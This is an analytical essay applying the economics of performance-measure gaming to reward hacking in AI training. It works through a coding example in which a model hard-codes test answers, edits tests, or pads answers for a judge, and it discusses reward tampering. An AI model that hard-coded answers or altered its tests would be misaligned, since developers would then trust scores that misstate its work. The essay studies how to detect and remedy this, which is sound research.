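In the working paper *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke turn this into a test. They propose comparing the correlation between a measure and the organization's true goal before and after the measure starts to count, and they infer gaming if the correlation falls. They report evidence of such a fall in a public-sector organization. The published version, *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), uses "distortions" instead of "gaming" in its title. That word is safer because a falling correlation shows that people responded to the measure in ways that did not serve the goal, but not whether they did the wrong real work or only inflated the numbers.

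### The penalty for drift as a cost

Baker's agent has a cost of effort that stops him from chasing the measure without limit. In training, the penalty for drifting from the starting model can take its place in the mathematics. Developers who use it maximize

b·E[P] − k·KL

where E[P] is the average score, b scales the reward and k sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to each output. It is the average logarithm of their ratio over the trained model's outputs, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

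Dividing this objective by b leaves the best model unchanged and gives E[P] − (k/b)·KL, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. If training divides scores by their standard deviation, only k matters. The best model gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(bP/k).

For the `median` task, suppose 90 per cent of the starting model's attempts fail, 8 per cent are general repairs and 2 per cent are hard-coded. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

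| b/k | Failures | General repairs | Hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| 6 | 2% | 78% | 20% |

A stronger reward makes both kinds of passing attempt more common and leaves their ratio at four to one. Similarly, Baker's agent responds to a higher piece rate by doing more of everything in fixed proportions. But the similarity holds only because both kinds of attempt score the same. If hard-coded answers scored even slightly higher, say because they ran faster, their share of the passing attempts would grow with b, and with a large enough b they would make up nearly all of them.

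The analogy also fails in how gains and losses are counted. An employer must compensate the agent for his effort, but a developer loses nothing from drift as such. In Baker's vector model, true value is bFG cos θ, which keeps rising with b as long as the angle is below 90 degrees. Beyond the best piece rate, only value minus the cost of effort falls. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that a developer with a roughly aligned grader should remove the penalty altogether. In practice, training without a penalty can make a system much worse than it was at the start, and the cost of effort cannot explain that.

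### Running out of room

One explanation is that the agent reaches the limits of what it can do. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study agents that move among a finite number of states. They describe an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state. The total true reward is the dot product of these frequencies with a list of true rewards. The total on the proxy, the imperfect reward used in training, is the dot product of the same frequencies with a list of proxy rewards. These are Baker's two equations with frequencies in place of *a*. After a projection removes whatever no policy can affect, the angle between the two lists is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

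This setting has no cost of effort, but the frequencies have to stay within a region with flat sides. Suppose x is careful work and y is quick work, true value is 3x + y, the measure is x + y, and the agent's time limits it to 2x + y ≤ 3. The angle between value and measure is only about 27 degrees. Starting from nothing, the agent raises the measure fastest by increasing x and y equally until both are 1, where true value is 4 and the measure is 2. The agent has then used all its time, but it can still raise the measure by replacing one unit of careful work with two of quick work. It ends with x = 0 and y = 3, so the measure has risen to 3 and true value has fallen to 3.

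Karwowski and colleagues show that if the angle is below 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the region, true reward must rise until the agent first meets a boundary. After that it may fall, and a larger angle or longer optimization makes a fall more likely. They then generated grids, trees and random environments of up to a few hundred states, with pairs of random rewards and a range of proxies between them. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure describes this mix of small artificial environments and is not an estimate of the rate for language models.

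They also give a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. A step that makes an angle of less than 90° − θ with the proxy can't reduce any true reward the developer considers possible. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward list, because beyond that point some possible true reward would fall. In the example, the rule stops the agent at x = y = 1.

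The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a limit on the angle θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from expensive expert judgements of true reward. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Correlation under a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use correlation instead of an angle. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with true reward over the states and actions that a base policy produces. The base policy could be typical human driving, or a language model before reinforcement learning. They define reward hacking as training a policy on the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy did. They chose this threshold because a designer who gets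 less true reward after training might as well have kept the base policy. They require only a positive correlation because an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was a multiple of the true reward, which is rarely the case.

Their main theorem puts a floor under the change in true reward:

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in P)/σ_P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

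Here σ_V and σ_P are standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measures how far behaviour has moved from that policy. It is the ratio of new to old frequency for each state and action, averaged over the new behaviour, minus 1. If the new policy drops half of the old behaviour and does the rest twice as often, χ² is 1. In that case, with r = 0.9, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any gain in true reward. The theorem guarantees nothing about behaviour that the base policy never produced.

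Baker's warning about correlation applies only in part to this approach, because training changes how often the model makes each kind of attempt. The correlation across attempts at the same task therefore measures how value responds when training favours high scores. If the penalty were proportional to χ² and no probability fell to zero, the algebra would be the same as in the vector model, with r in place of cos θ and a best attainable share of r². For the `median` attempts above, r is about 0.88 and r² about 0.78 if only general repairs count as valuable. A chatbot cannot choose its prompts, so a correlation across tasks that arises because some prompts are easier than others is a form of shared luck. The definition pools the correlation within tasks with the correlation across them.

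Laidlaw and colleagues tested their ideas in five simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars earned reward for average speed and learned to block the on-ramps, so that the highway ran freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
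|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, true reward fell below that of the base policy in every environment, even though the proxy and true reward were correlated at the start. The ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse, but true reward barely improved in pandemic policy and insulin dosing. An insulin policy can change its actions only slightly, giving a little less than usual each time, and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range over many doses. A penalty on the states the policy reaches detects this. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but Laidlaw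 and colleagues expect them to diverge as models work over many turns and use tools.

They also prefer χ² to KL because it penalizes unfamiliar behaviour more heavily. If the trained model produces an output a thousand times as often as before, KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 7, while χ² uses the ratio itself, 1,000.

The penalized results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each method. A developer who could not measure true reward would have to guess that strength. In the chatbot experiment, a larger reward model was used in place of true reward, so the result shows only that the penalty kept one model's scores in line with another's.

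The environments also contain different failures. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political consequences of decisions, which is neglect. The insulin proxy gives saving money more weight than the patient's health, which is closer to misweighting. The tomato robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered, which is manipulation. All three have a positive r and a fall below the base policy, so the definition classifies each as reward hacking but does not distinguish between them, and neither would cos θ.

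The threshold can also miss an increase in hard-coding. In the `median` example with b/k = 3, the share of general repairs rises from 8 to 55 per cent, so the trained model is far better than the base policy and by this definition has not hacked its reward. But it now hard-codes 14 per cent of its attempts, seven times as many as before, and most people who read those attempts would call them reward hacking.

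*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later used the definition to prove that the best policy for a repaired proxy gets at least as much true reward as a reference policy. The guarantee covers only overall true reward, so a model could meet it and still hard-code some answers if it gained enough from honest work elsewhere.

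## Raising the score without raising value

Neglect and manipulation can produce exactly the same angle between f and g. Showing this requires a definition of manipulation, a word economists use in at least three ways. An agent may do something that raises the measure but has no value to the principal. He may learn, after signing the contract, where the measure is easiest to raise, and concentrate his effort there. Or he may falsify the report the principal uses to calculate his pay.

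### Worthless actions as a kind of distortion

*Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (Feltham and Xie, 1994) uses the same two lists as Baker's later model. As Gibbs and colleagues explain, manipulation in this framework means g includes some actions that f does not, such as hard-coding.

Gibbs and colleagues object that this is "really a special case of distorted incentives". A measure can be distorted because it gives the wrong weights to valuable tasks or because it rewards tasks with no value, and the same equations cover both. The firm can foresee either problem when it writes the contract, and in both cases it responds by putting less weight on the measure.

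The algebra is correct, but whether the special case needs separate treatment depends on what the principal wants to know. For example, with three actions, suppose a developer values correctness at 4 per unit, readability at 3 and hard-coding at 0, so that f = (4, 3, 0). The agent's cost is half the sum of its squared actions. Ideally, the agent would supply 4 units of correctness, 3 of readability and no hard-coding. This would be worth 25 to the developer and cost the agent 12.5, for a joint gain of 12.5.

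One grader measures correctness properly but leaves out readability. A second grader gives the right weight to both kinds of honest work but also gives 3.75 points for each unit of hard-coding.

| | Neglectful measure | Manipulable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (g) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 3.75) |
| cos θ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best piece rate | 1 | 0.64 |
| Correctness supplied | 4 | 2.56 |
| Readability supplied | 0 | 1.92 |
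| Hard-coding supplied | 0 | 2.4 |
| True value | 16 | 16 |
| Joint gain | 8 | 8 |
| Bonus paid | 16 | 16 |
| Score | 16 | 25 |

Neglect is a zero in g where f has a positive number, and manipulation is a positive number in g where f has a zero. Exchanging f and g turns one into the other but doesn't change the cosine, because its formula is symmetric. When risk doesn't matter, the joint gain depends only on the cosine, so it doesn't change either.

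The bonus is also the same, because in this model the best piece rate equals the true value behind each point of the score. At a rate of 0.64, the principal pays 0.64 × 25 = 16 for work worth 16. The low rate already allows for the inflation in the score, so a principal who has found the best rate and uses the score only to calculate pay doesn't need to know which failure she faces.

A developer who also uses the score to judge the work needs to know whether the measure is neglectful or manipulable. Under the neglectful measure, the score of 16 matches the value of the work. Under the manipulable measure, the score is 25, which is what the ideal work would have scored and been worth. A developer who saw that score could conclude that nothing was wrong, even though nine of the points came from hard-coding.

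### Comparing the score with something else

The gap between score and value distinguishes these two cases only if the developer has set the units so that a point of score on honest work represents a unit of value. If the grader halved every entry in the manipulable measure, the best piece rate would double to 1.28 and the agent would act exactly as before. The angle would not change, but the score would fall from 25 to 12.5, which is below the work's value of 16, so it would no longer look inflated.

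Misweighting can also create a gap between score and true value without any manipulation. In the earlier example, where the grader reversed the developer's weights on correctness and readability, the score at the best piece rate is 24 and true value is about 23. That gap is small, but a grader that greatly overvalued one real quality could produce a large one. A gap in properly calibrated units therefore rules out pure neglect but does not prove manipulation.

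The developer can learn more by measuring the same qualities again in a way the agent could not have prepared for. Suppose she ran the work through new tests that used the same weights but gave no credit for hard-coded answers. The neglectful measure would again give 16 and the misweighted one 24, but the manipulable measure would fall from 25 to 16. She can make this comparison without knowing the work's true value, which is useful because she would have rewarded true value in the first place if she could measure it.

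### Learning where the measure is weak

The developer in this example knows before training starts how much hard-coding will raise the reward. In practice, employees often learn more about their performance measure once they are in the job. Gibbs and colleagues call this a "more subtle sense" of manipulation and suggest modelling it as Baker did in 1992. The agent then exploits the measure in some states of the world but not in others, so the principal cannot say in advance how distorted the agent's incentives will be.

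This definition concerns what the agent knows and when he learns it, not whether his work has value. Baker's scientist had private knowledge, but all his patents were genuine. Another agent could use the same kind of knowledge to do something worthless.

Suppose the agent can see the tests on half of his tasks, where g is (4, 3, 3.75), but not on the other half, where hard-coding earns nothing and g is (4, 3, 0). The principal doesn't know which are which, so she has to set one piece rate for all of them, and the best is about 0.78. True value is then about 19.5 on every task. The score is also 19.5 where the tests are hidden, but 30.5 where the agent can see them. The joint gain averages 9.8, compared with 8 when the tests are always visible, because the agent can cheat only half the time. But the principal has lowered the piece rate to allow for cheating on the visible tasks, and this reduces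 honest work on the hidden ones too.

The tasks with visible tests look like the agent's best work. A principal who studied the highest-scoring cases to learn what good work looks like would therefore pick the ones with the most hard-coding.

### Falsifying the report

In the examples so far, the agent changes his work and the result is measured accurately. He can instead change the number without changing the work. *Performance Measure Manipulation* (Demski, 1998) studies a manager who does this by shifting output from one period to another.

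Each period's output is the sum of two parts, each worth 0 or 1 unit. The manager reports the first period's output. At the end of the second period everyone sees the total for both periods, so any misstatement in the first period must be offset in the second. The manager may see one part of the second period's output before he files his first report, which lets him lie safely.

Suppose the manager produced nothing in the first period but knows that at least one unit will come in the second. He can report 1 for the first period. The total will be 1 or 2, which leaves an unsuspicious 0 or 1 for the second period. If he had lied without knowing this, the total might have been 0, and his report of 1 would have implied an output of minus one for the second period. Demski assumes that an auditor rules out any report that later events might prove false, so the manager cheats only when he knows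 the total can't expose him.

Whether the manager wants to smooth his output across periods depends on the pay schedule. Suppose a period pays $0 for no output, $6,000 for one unit and $10,000 for two. A bad period followed by a good one then pays $10,000, but two average periods pay $12,000. The manager can earn the higher amount by counting one of the good period's units in the bad period, so that both look average. If two units paid $14,000 instead, he would lose money by smoothing.

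Once the manager has done the work, lying doesn't change the firm's total output, but it can damage the information the firm uses to reward effort. Demski finds that if the manager rarely gets early news, the firm may tolerate some false reports, since changing the pay schedule to prevent them would cost more than they do. If the false reports destroy too much information, the firm should change the schedule so that the manager no longer gains by lying.

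In one case, the firm should encourage the false report. Suppose the manager gets early news only if he has worked hard. Then only a hard-working manager can smooth his results without the auditor noticing, so smooth results become evidence of effort. The vector model can treat falsification as one more worthless action, with an entry of zero in f, but this leaves out the possibility that the principal can learn something even from a false report.

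Demski's manager can't change the two-period total, but other models let the manager inflate reported earnings outright, at a cost to himself. In *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, he privately observes the firm's earnings and can spend resources to exaggerate them. The paper shows that pay based on reported earnings cannot give him an incentive both to maximize profit and to report it honestly, because any bonus strong enough to make him care about earnings also makes him care about the report. Even an efficient contract therefore has to tolerate some exaggeration.

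### What car dealers do about it

If manipulation were just another distortion in practice, firms would presumably deal with it as they deal with other distortions. Gibbs and colleagues had data that could show whether they do. In March 1999 they sent surveys to the owners and managers of 1,203 American car dealerships, and at least one person replied from 326 of them. The managers described up to three formula-based bonuses, most of them based on some version of profit, and rated the measure behind each on a scale from 1 to 5.

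Managers rated distortion in two ways, by how far the measure caused them to focus on short-term goals and how far it encouraged cooperation with other departments. They also rated how far it motivated them to manipulate the measure to meet the target. The study then related these ratings to the size of the main bonus and to the managers' other rewards.

| Type of reward | Association with distortion | Association with manipulability |
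|---|---|---|
| Main bonus | Larger if the measure encourages cooperation; somewhat smaller if it causes a short-term focus | No clear association |
| Second and third bonuses | Larger if their measures encourage cooperation better than the main one does | Larger if their measures are less manipulable than the main one |
| Autonomy, raises, promotion and job security | Little, apart from a link between short-term focus and promotion | All four depend more on meeting the target if the measure is manipulable |
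| Discretionary bonus | No clear association | Smaller after a large main bonus on a manipulable measure |

When a performance measure scored one point higher for encouraging cooperation, the main bonus was about $13,600 larger. When it scored one point higher for manipulability, the main bonus was about $2,700 smaller, but the standard error was $4,100, which is consistent with a reduction of $10,000 or with a small increase. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether the main bonus responded to manipulability.

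The other rewards show a clearer pattern. Dealerships sometimes pay a discretionary bonus, whose size the manager's boss decides afterwards. For a manager who had earned a main bonus of $50,000, the discretionary bonus was about $2,000 smaller when the measure was one point more manipulable. Missing the target also hurt a manager's prospects more when the measure was manipulable. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that this is because a manager who misses a target he could have reached by manipulation must have performed very badly.

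They conclude that dealerships use judgement after the event to deal with manipulation, perhaps because it is easier to detect then. On average, the main measure was no harder to manipulate than the one used for the second bonus. The dealerships may have had no better option, because most of the available measures were financial, and a manager can often delay a sale or an expense until after the end of the year.

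The data are weaker than the pattern suggests because they are managers' opinions of their own pay, and a large bonus may itself make managers more aware of ways to manipulate the measure. Gibbs and colleagues also acknowledge that the question about manipulation could cover worthless actions, opportunism or both. Still, the two ratings are associated with different rewards, which would be hard to explain if managers saw no difference between a measure that discourages cooperation and one that invites manipulation. The published version of the study, *Performance measure properties and incentive system design* (2009), still treats the two as separate properties.

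### A statistical test for gaming

Courty and Marschke look for a falling correlation between a measure and true value. They also try to detect gaming, by which they mean unproductive actions that raise the measure at the expense of value. Sloof and van Praag (2014) explain in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* that a fall in the covariance between the measure and true value is evidence of gaming, provided that overall incentives have not weakened.

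Correlation is covariance divided by the standard deviation of each quantity. Suppose that honest work varies from year to year and adds equally to value and the measure. Suppose also that manipulation varies independently of honest work and adds only to the measure. Manipulation then lowers the correlation, because it makes the measure vary more. The covariance stays the same, because honest work is still the only source of variation that value and the measure share. If manipulation also destroys value, the covariance falls too, because it then raises the measure while lowering value.

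This test could therefore miss manipulation that adds no value but doesn't reduce it either. If a model hard-coded answers while still doing as much honest work, the correlation between test results and correctness would fall, but the covariance might not change.

Courty and Marschke applied their method to agencies running a federal job-training programme in the United States and, according to Sloof and van Praag, found weak support for distortion. Sloof and van Praag applied the method to company directors whose bonuses depended on Economic Value Added, which the consulting firm Stern Stewart developed. This measure is operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the company uses. With a charge of 10 per cent, a company that earns $12 million on $100 million of capital has added $2 million. Sloof and van Praag used the return to shareholders, relative to that of similar companies,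 as their indicator of true value.

They found 67 listed companies that had introduced the measure into directors' pay, mostly in the mid-1990s. Companies are especially likely to adopt a measure when it happens to have tracked their share price well, and that correlation would tend to fall afterwards even if nobody did anything wrong. They therefore compared adopters with companies that had started with a similar correlation, as well as with companies of similar size in the same industry. The table gives their results for the eight years before and eight years after adoption.

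| Comparison | Correlation, adopters | Correlation, others | Covariance, adopters | Covariance, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry and similar size (34 pairs) | 0.30 → 0.07 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 1.7 → 0.9 | 1.0 → 4.3 |
| Similar starting correlation (31 pairs) | 0.23 → 0.01 | 0.24 → 0.17 | 0.7 → −0.1 | 2.7 → 5.8 |

The correlation fell more among adopters in both comparisons, which is reasonable evidence of distortion. The evidence is weaker in the comparison where the starting correlations match, because the difference is not statistically significant with ten years on each side instead of eight.

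Sloof and van Praag read the covariances as evidence of gaming, since the difference between adopters and other companies is significant in every comparison. But most of that difference comes from a rise among the companies that did not adopt the measure. In the comparison by industry and size, the adopters' covariance fell by 0.8, which could easily be due to chance, while the other companies' covariance rose by 3.3. To conclude that there was gaming, they have to assume that the adopters' covariance would have risen just as much without the new bonus.

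Even if the test identifies gaming, it doesn't isolate manipulation. Sloof and van Praag mention two ways a director could raise this year's Economic Value Added at the expense of later years. He could shift reported profits between years, much as Demski's manager does. Or he could turn down a sound investment because it would lower the figure for a year or two, which is closer to neglect. They cite a study by Wallace, which found that companies with this kind of bonus sold more assets, invested less and used their remaining assets more intensively. Some of that may have been good management, but even if it was not, the directors had still reported real events accurately.

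### Teachers who changed answers

Manipulation is easier to identify when it leaves traces in the measure itself. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers in Chicago's public schools who had altered their students' answers on standardized tests. A one-year jump in a class's scores may be due to an excellent teacher, so Jacob and Levitt combined two signs. One was an unusually large gain that disappeared the following year. The other was an improbable pattern in the answers, such as a run of identical answers from many students in the same class, or students who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

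They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The estimate is a minimum because a careful teacher could avoid both signs, for instance by changing only a few scattered answers.

The school system then let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than a hundred classrooms in the spring of 2002, as they report in a companion paper, *Catching Cheating Teachers*. Scores fell sharply in the classes they had identified as likely cases of cheating, while classes with equally large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains.

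This is the same comparison with fresh tests as in the three-action example, but done with people. It could not have detected a teacher who had merely neglected writing in order to drill the tested skills.

### Remedies for each kind of manipulation

If the principal can foresee a worthless action, she can add a second measure to counter it, and this measure can help even if it is worse than the first. Suppose a second set of tests gives the same credit for honest work but twice as many points for hard-coding, so that its weights are (4, 3, 7.5). If a developer rewards twice the score on the original tests minus the score on the new ones, the combined weights are (4, 3, 0), which match what she values exactly. The agent gains nothing by hard-coding because the points it earns on the new tests are subtracted and cancel the doubled points from the original ones.

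This cancellation works only for the trick the developer had in mind. If the agent finds another that adds ten points to both scores, the combined score still rises by ten. Test error is also a problem for an agent that dislikes risk, because if the two sets have independent errors of equal variance, the combined score has five times the variance of either score alone.

Revising the measure to fix the wrong failure achieves much less. Suppose the developer thought the problem was that the measure gave readability too little weight, when in fact it could be manipulated, and so doubled that weight. The joint gain would rise from 8 to about 8.7, since readable code would then make up more of the score. If she instead made hard-coding earn no points, the joint gain would rise to 12.5.

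Opportunism is a reason to review the work later, because the principal may learn only afterwards what the agent knew at the time. In the example where half the tasks have visible tests, suppose she learns before paying which tasks those were. She can then pay a piece rate of 0.64 for those tasks and 1 for the rest. If the agent knows in advance that she will do this, the average joint gain rises from 9.8 to 10.25. The improvement is modest because she learns only where hard-coding was possible. If she also learned how many points came from hard-coding and could refuse to pay for them, the average joint gain would reach the full 12.5.

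A review affects what a model learns in training only if it changes the reward, whereas an employee who expects a review may behave honestly even if it never happens. A developer can still review a random sample of attempts during training and penalize any hard-coded ones heavily enough that hard-coding lowers the model's average reward.

The natural remedy for falsification is to protect the measuring process. *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation* (Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic, 2014) studies a manager who knows his own productivity before the firm hires him and can inflate reported earnings at a cost. The best contract depends less on reported earnings than it would if he could not inflate them. The model predicts less manipulation, more output and a more valuable firm when inflating earnings is costlier, for example because the firm has better governance.

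They also predict that pay should rise more steeply at higher levels of reported earnings. At the dealerships that Gibbs and colleagues surveyed, every main bonus formula whose rate changed became steeper as performance improved. This does not strongly support the prediction, because the rate could also rise to compensate for the extra effort each further sale requires, which is how the survey interprets it.

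The three-action example leads to similar conclusions about protection, even though its manager has no private knowledge of his productivity. The third action can represent either hard-coding or inflating the report, and the principal can make it harder than honest work.

| Cost of manipulation relative to honest work | Best piece rate | True value | Points from manipulation | Score | Joint gain |
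|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.64 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 8 |
| Four times as high | 0.88 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 25 | 11 |
| Prohibitive | 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |

Protection makes a stronger bonus worthwhile, which leads the agent to do more honest work. The score is 25 in every row, so a principal who judged the protection by the score would think it had achieved nothing.

If she made manipulation impossible but left the piece rate at 0.64, the agent would do the same honest work as before, but the score would drop from 25 to 16, and she might even think the change had done harm. The nine lost points were never worth anything. Value would increase only when she raised the piece rate.

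## Classifying test special-casing and grader exploitation

Economists define neglect and manipulation with two lists of numbers, f and g. A developer reading a model's code doesn't have these lists. When a function has passed its tests, she can learn most of what she needs to know about whether something went wrong, and what, by answering three questions.

The *value question* is whether the action would have any value if nobody looked at the score. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) consider students who want higher scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. A student might learn the material better, take test-preparation lessons or cheat. If the scores were lost, the learning would still have value but the cheating would not. They point out that much earlier research on gaming automatic classifiers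 assumed that changing one's behaviour to get a better result never improves the person, which would make every response to a measure manipulation.

The *process question* is whether the action leaves the measuring process unchanged, which separates tampering from everything else. The *accuracy question* is whether the score still accurately reflects what the developer takes it to measure. With a hard-coded `median`, it is true that all five tests passed, but the developer normally takes a pass to mean "this function computes medians", which is false.

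| Behaviour | Value without the score? | Process unchanged? | Score still true? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound repair that is hard to maintain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neglect |
| Code that passes the visible tests and fails on other inputs | Some | Yes | In part | Depends on how much it covers |
| Lookup table of expected answers | Next to none | Yes | No | Manipulation |
| Altered tests | Usually less than none | No | No | Tampering |
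| Answer padded to please a model judge | Little or none | Yes | No | Manipulation or misweighting |
| Code that satisfies a test contradicting the task description | Depends on what the developer wants | Yes | Depends on the same thing | Unclear |

Altered tests can be worse than useless because the developer loses the tests that would have caught the bug. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

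Padding is harder to classify. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. If readers want some of the extra explanation, this is misweighting, because the reward model gives too much weight to a real quality. Adding words that no reader would want, such as remarks meant only for the judge, is manipulation.

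### Partial solutions and legitimate tables

Suppose the model repairs `median` but rounds the average to one decimal place. The function now passes the tests and is right for every list of whole numbers, because their medians end in .0 or .5. For the list 0.25, 0.5, however, it returns 0.4 instead of 0.375. A narrower repair that handles only lists of two or four numbers would also pass, as would the narrowest, which handles only the two lists in the failing tests.

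There are 100,010,000 lists of two or four whole numbers between 1 and 100. The two hard-coded answers cover about one in 50 million of them, and the rounding version covers them all. The value of the code falls gradually between these extremes, so any line between a poor solution and a fake one is partly arbitrary. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* therefore gives the language model that inspects the code a separate label, "heuristic", alongside "legitimate", "reward hacking" and "error".

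Hard-coding is sometimes the right solution, depending on whether the hard-coded values cover the inputs that users will supply. If a function should return the name of a month from its number, the specification is a table with twelve entries, and it is reasonable to copy that table into the code. Every expected answer in a test of all twelve months would then appear in the function, but an auditor who changed the input from 3 to 4 would still get "April". If the tests covered only four months and the model entered only those four, it would be special-casing.

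The escalation study counts a lookup as hard-coding when it returns a canned value "in place of computing a solution". A lookup of month names doesn't qualify, because there is nothing to compute.

### Special-casing as neglect or manipulation

One can reasonably argue that special-casing is neglect. The developer wants correct answers on all lists but measures only the tested ones. The model answers all the tested lists correctly but leaves out generality, which isn't measured, much as the teacher with a bonus for basic skills cut back on creative writing.

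The comparison fails because lessons in basic skills are useful to students, while the answer for the list 10, 20 is by itself almost useless to the developer. She already knew that answer when she wrote the test, and she included the list only to represent all the others.

Adding tests also has different effects in the two cases, which counts against this argument. If the school adds a writing test, the teacher has a reason to teach writing. More tests of `median` help only if the model can't see them, but they don't have to measure a new quality.

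The argument for classifying a lookup table as manipulation is that it raises the score and has no use beyond the tests. The second claim is false for a table of month names, only partly true of a repair that handles short lists, and practically true of a table with two of 100 million possible entries.

Some of the disagreement comes from what people put into f and g. If the entries are actions, with general repair first and hard-coding second, then f is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1), which is manipulation. The angle between them is 45 degrees, and by the cosine index the developer can get half of the ideal gain. Now suppose the entries are qualities of the output, with correctness on the tested lists first and correctness on all other lists second. If the tested answers have no value of their own, f is (0, 1) and g is (1, 0). Generality appears as a neglected quality, but the angle is 90 degrees,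 which implies that the tests are useless as a reward.

That implication is wrong, because in the earlier example with a penalty for drift, rewarding the same tests raised the share of general repairs from 8 to 55 per cent. The index rests on the assumption that the agent can supply each quality separately, but a general repair supplies both at once. Training reinforces whole attempts, so actions are a better basis than separate qualities for predicting a reward's effect.

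Counting qualities doesn't always make a failure look like neglect, either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward as α times the true acceptability of an answer plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature, which the preference data reward even though it has no intrinsic connection with acceptability. This describes manipulation in terms of qualities, and it can do so because the list includes a worthless quality, which Wang and Huang's index can't handle. The list for `median` also includes one, since it gives the tested answers a positive weight in g and zero in f. The neglect argument works only if those answers are worth something in themselves.

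Special-casing is best classed as manipulation when the tested inputs are a negligible share of the inputs users will supply. It becomes more like neglect as that share grows.

### Tests that contradict the description

Suppose the description of the `median` task asks for the average of the two middle values, but a sixth test expects 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A correct function returns 2.5 and fails. *The Verification Horizon* calls this a false negative and notes that it penalizes correct behaviour in training.

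The model could add a line that returns 3 for that one list. If the developer wants what the description asks for, this line makes the function slightly worse and the score inaccurate. But an older program might rely on getting 3, in which case the test is right and the line is a legitimate exception. We can't judge the function's value or the score's accuracy until someone specifies whether the description or the test reflects what the developer wants.

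The model could instead correct the expected answer to 2.5. This changes the measuring process and, if the description is right, makes the score more accurate. Since it adds value, it isn't manipulation by the economists' definition. A developer still has good reason to forbid such edits, because she would have to check each one herself to see whether it was a correction or a cheat.

A third possibility is to leave the test failing and report the conflict. This is the most useful response when the model can't tell which side of the conflict is right, but an ordinary test suite doesn't reward it. In some runs, the escalation study provides a tool for reporting defects to an independent authority. It also cites an OpenAI proposal for graders that reward a model in training for identifying a broken task and stopping safely.

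### Reward gaming and reward tampering

The best-known division in the AI literature is close to the process question. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and distinguish it from "gaming" a reward function. Under their definition, an agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making a condition fail that the user assumes will hold, such as that the agent does not edit the function's source code.

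In their example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent corrects this error by passing the user, and it can step on certain squares to switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The user assumes that the agent will neither walk around her nor step on those squares. An agent that maximizes its reward sets both values to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

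Walking around the user counts as tampering even though it leaves the reward function unchanged. Answering the process question therefore requires comparing how the measuring process ran with how the developer expected it to run. Editing a test file is not tampering if the developer asked the model to write better tests and uses something else to grade them.

The division between gaming and tampering doesn't match the economists' division. Tampering is close to falsifying a report, but "gaming" can cover misweighted rewards, padding and hard-coding. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also classifies inputs that fool a reward model as gaming, and argues that developers could in principle solve gaming problems by improving the reward model. Knowing only that a model didn't tamper therefore doesn't tell a developer whether its score is accurate.

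The division helps in choosing a remedy. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that judge their plans by their current reward function. If such an agent also ignores how later changes to that function will affect its behaviour, it has no reason to alter the function or avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds. If it accounts for those changes, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. For `median`, judging every plan by the original tests would remove the gain from editing them, but hard-coding would score as well as before.

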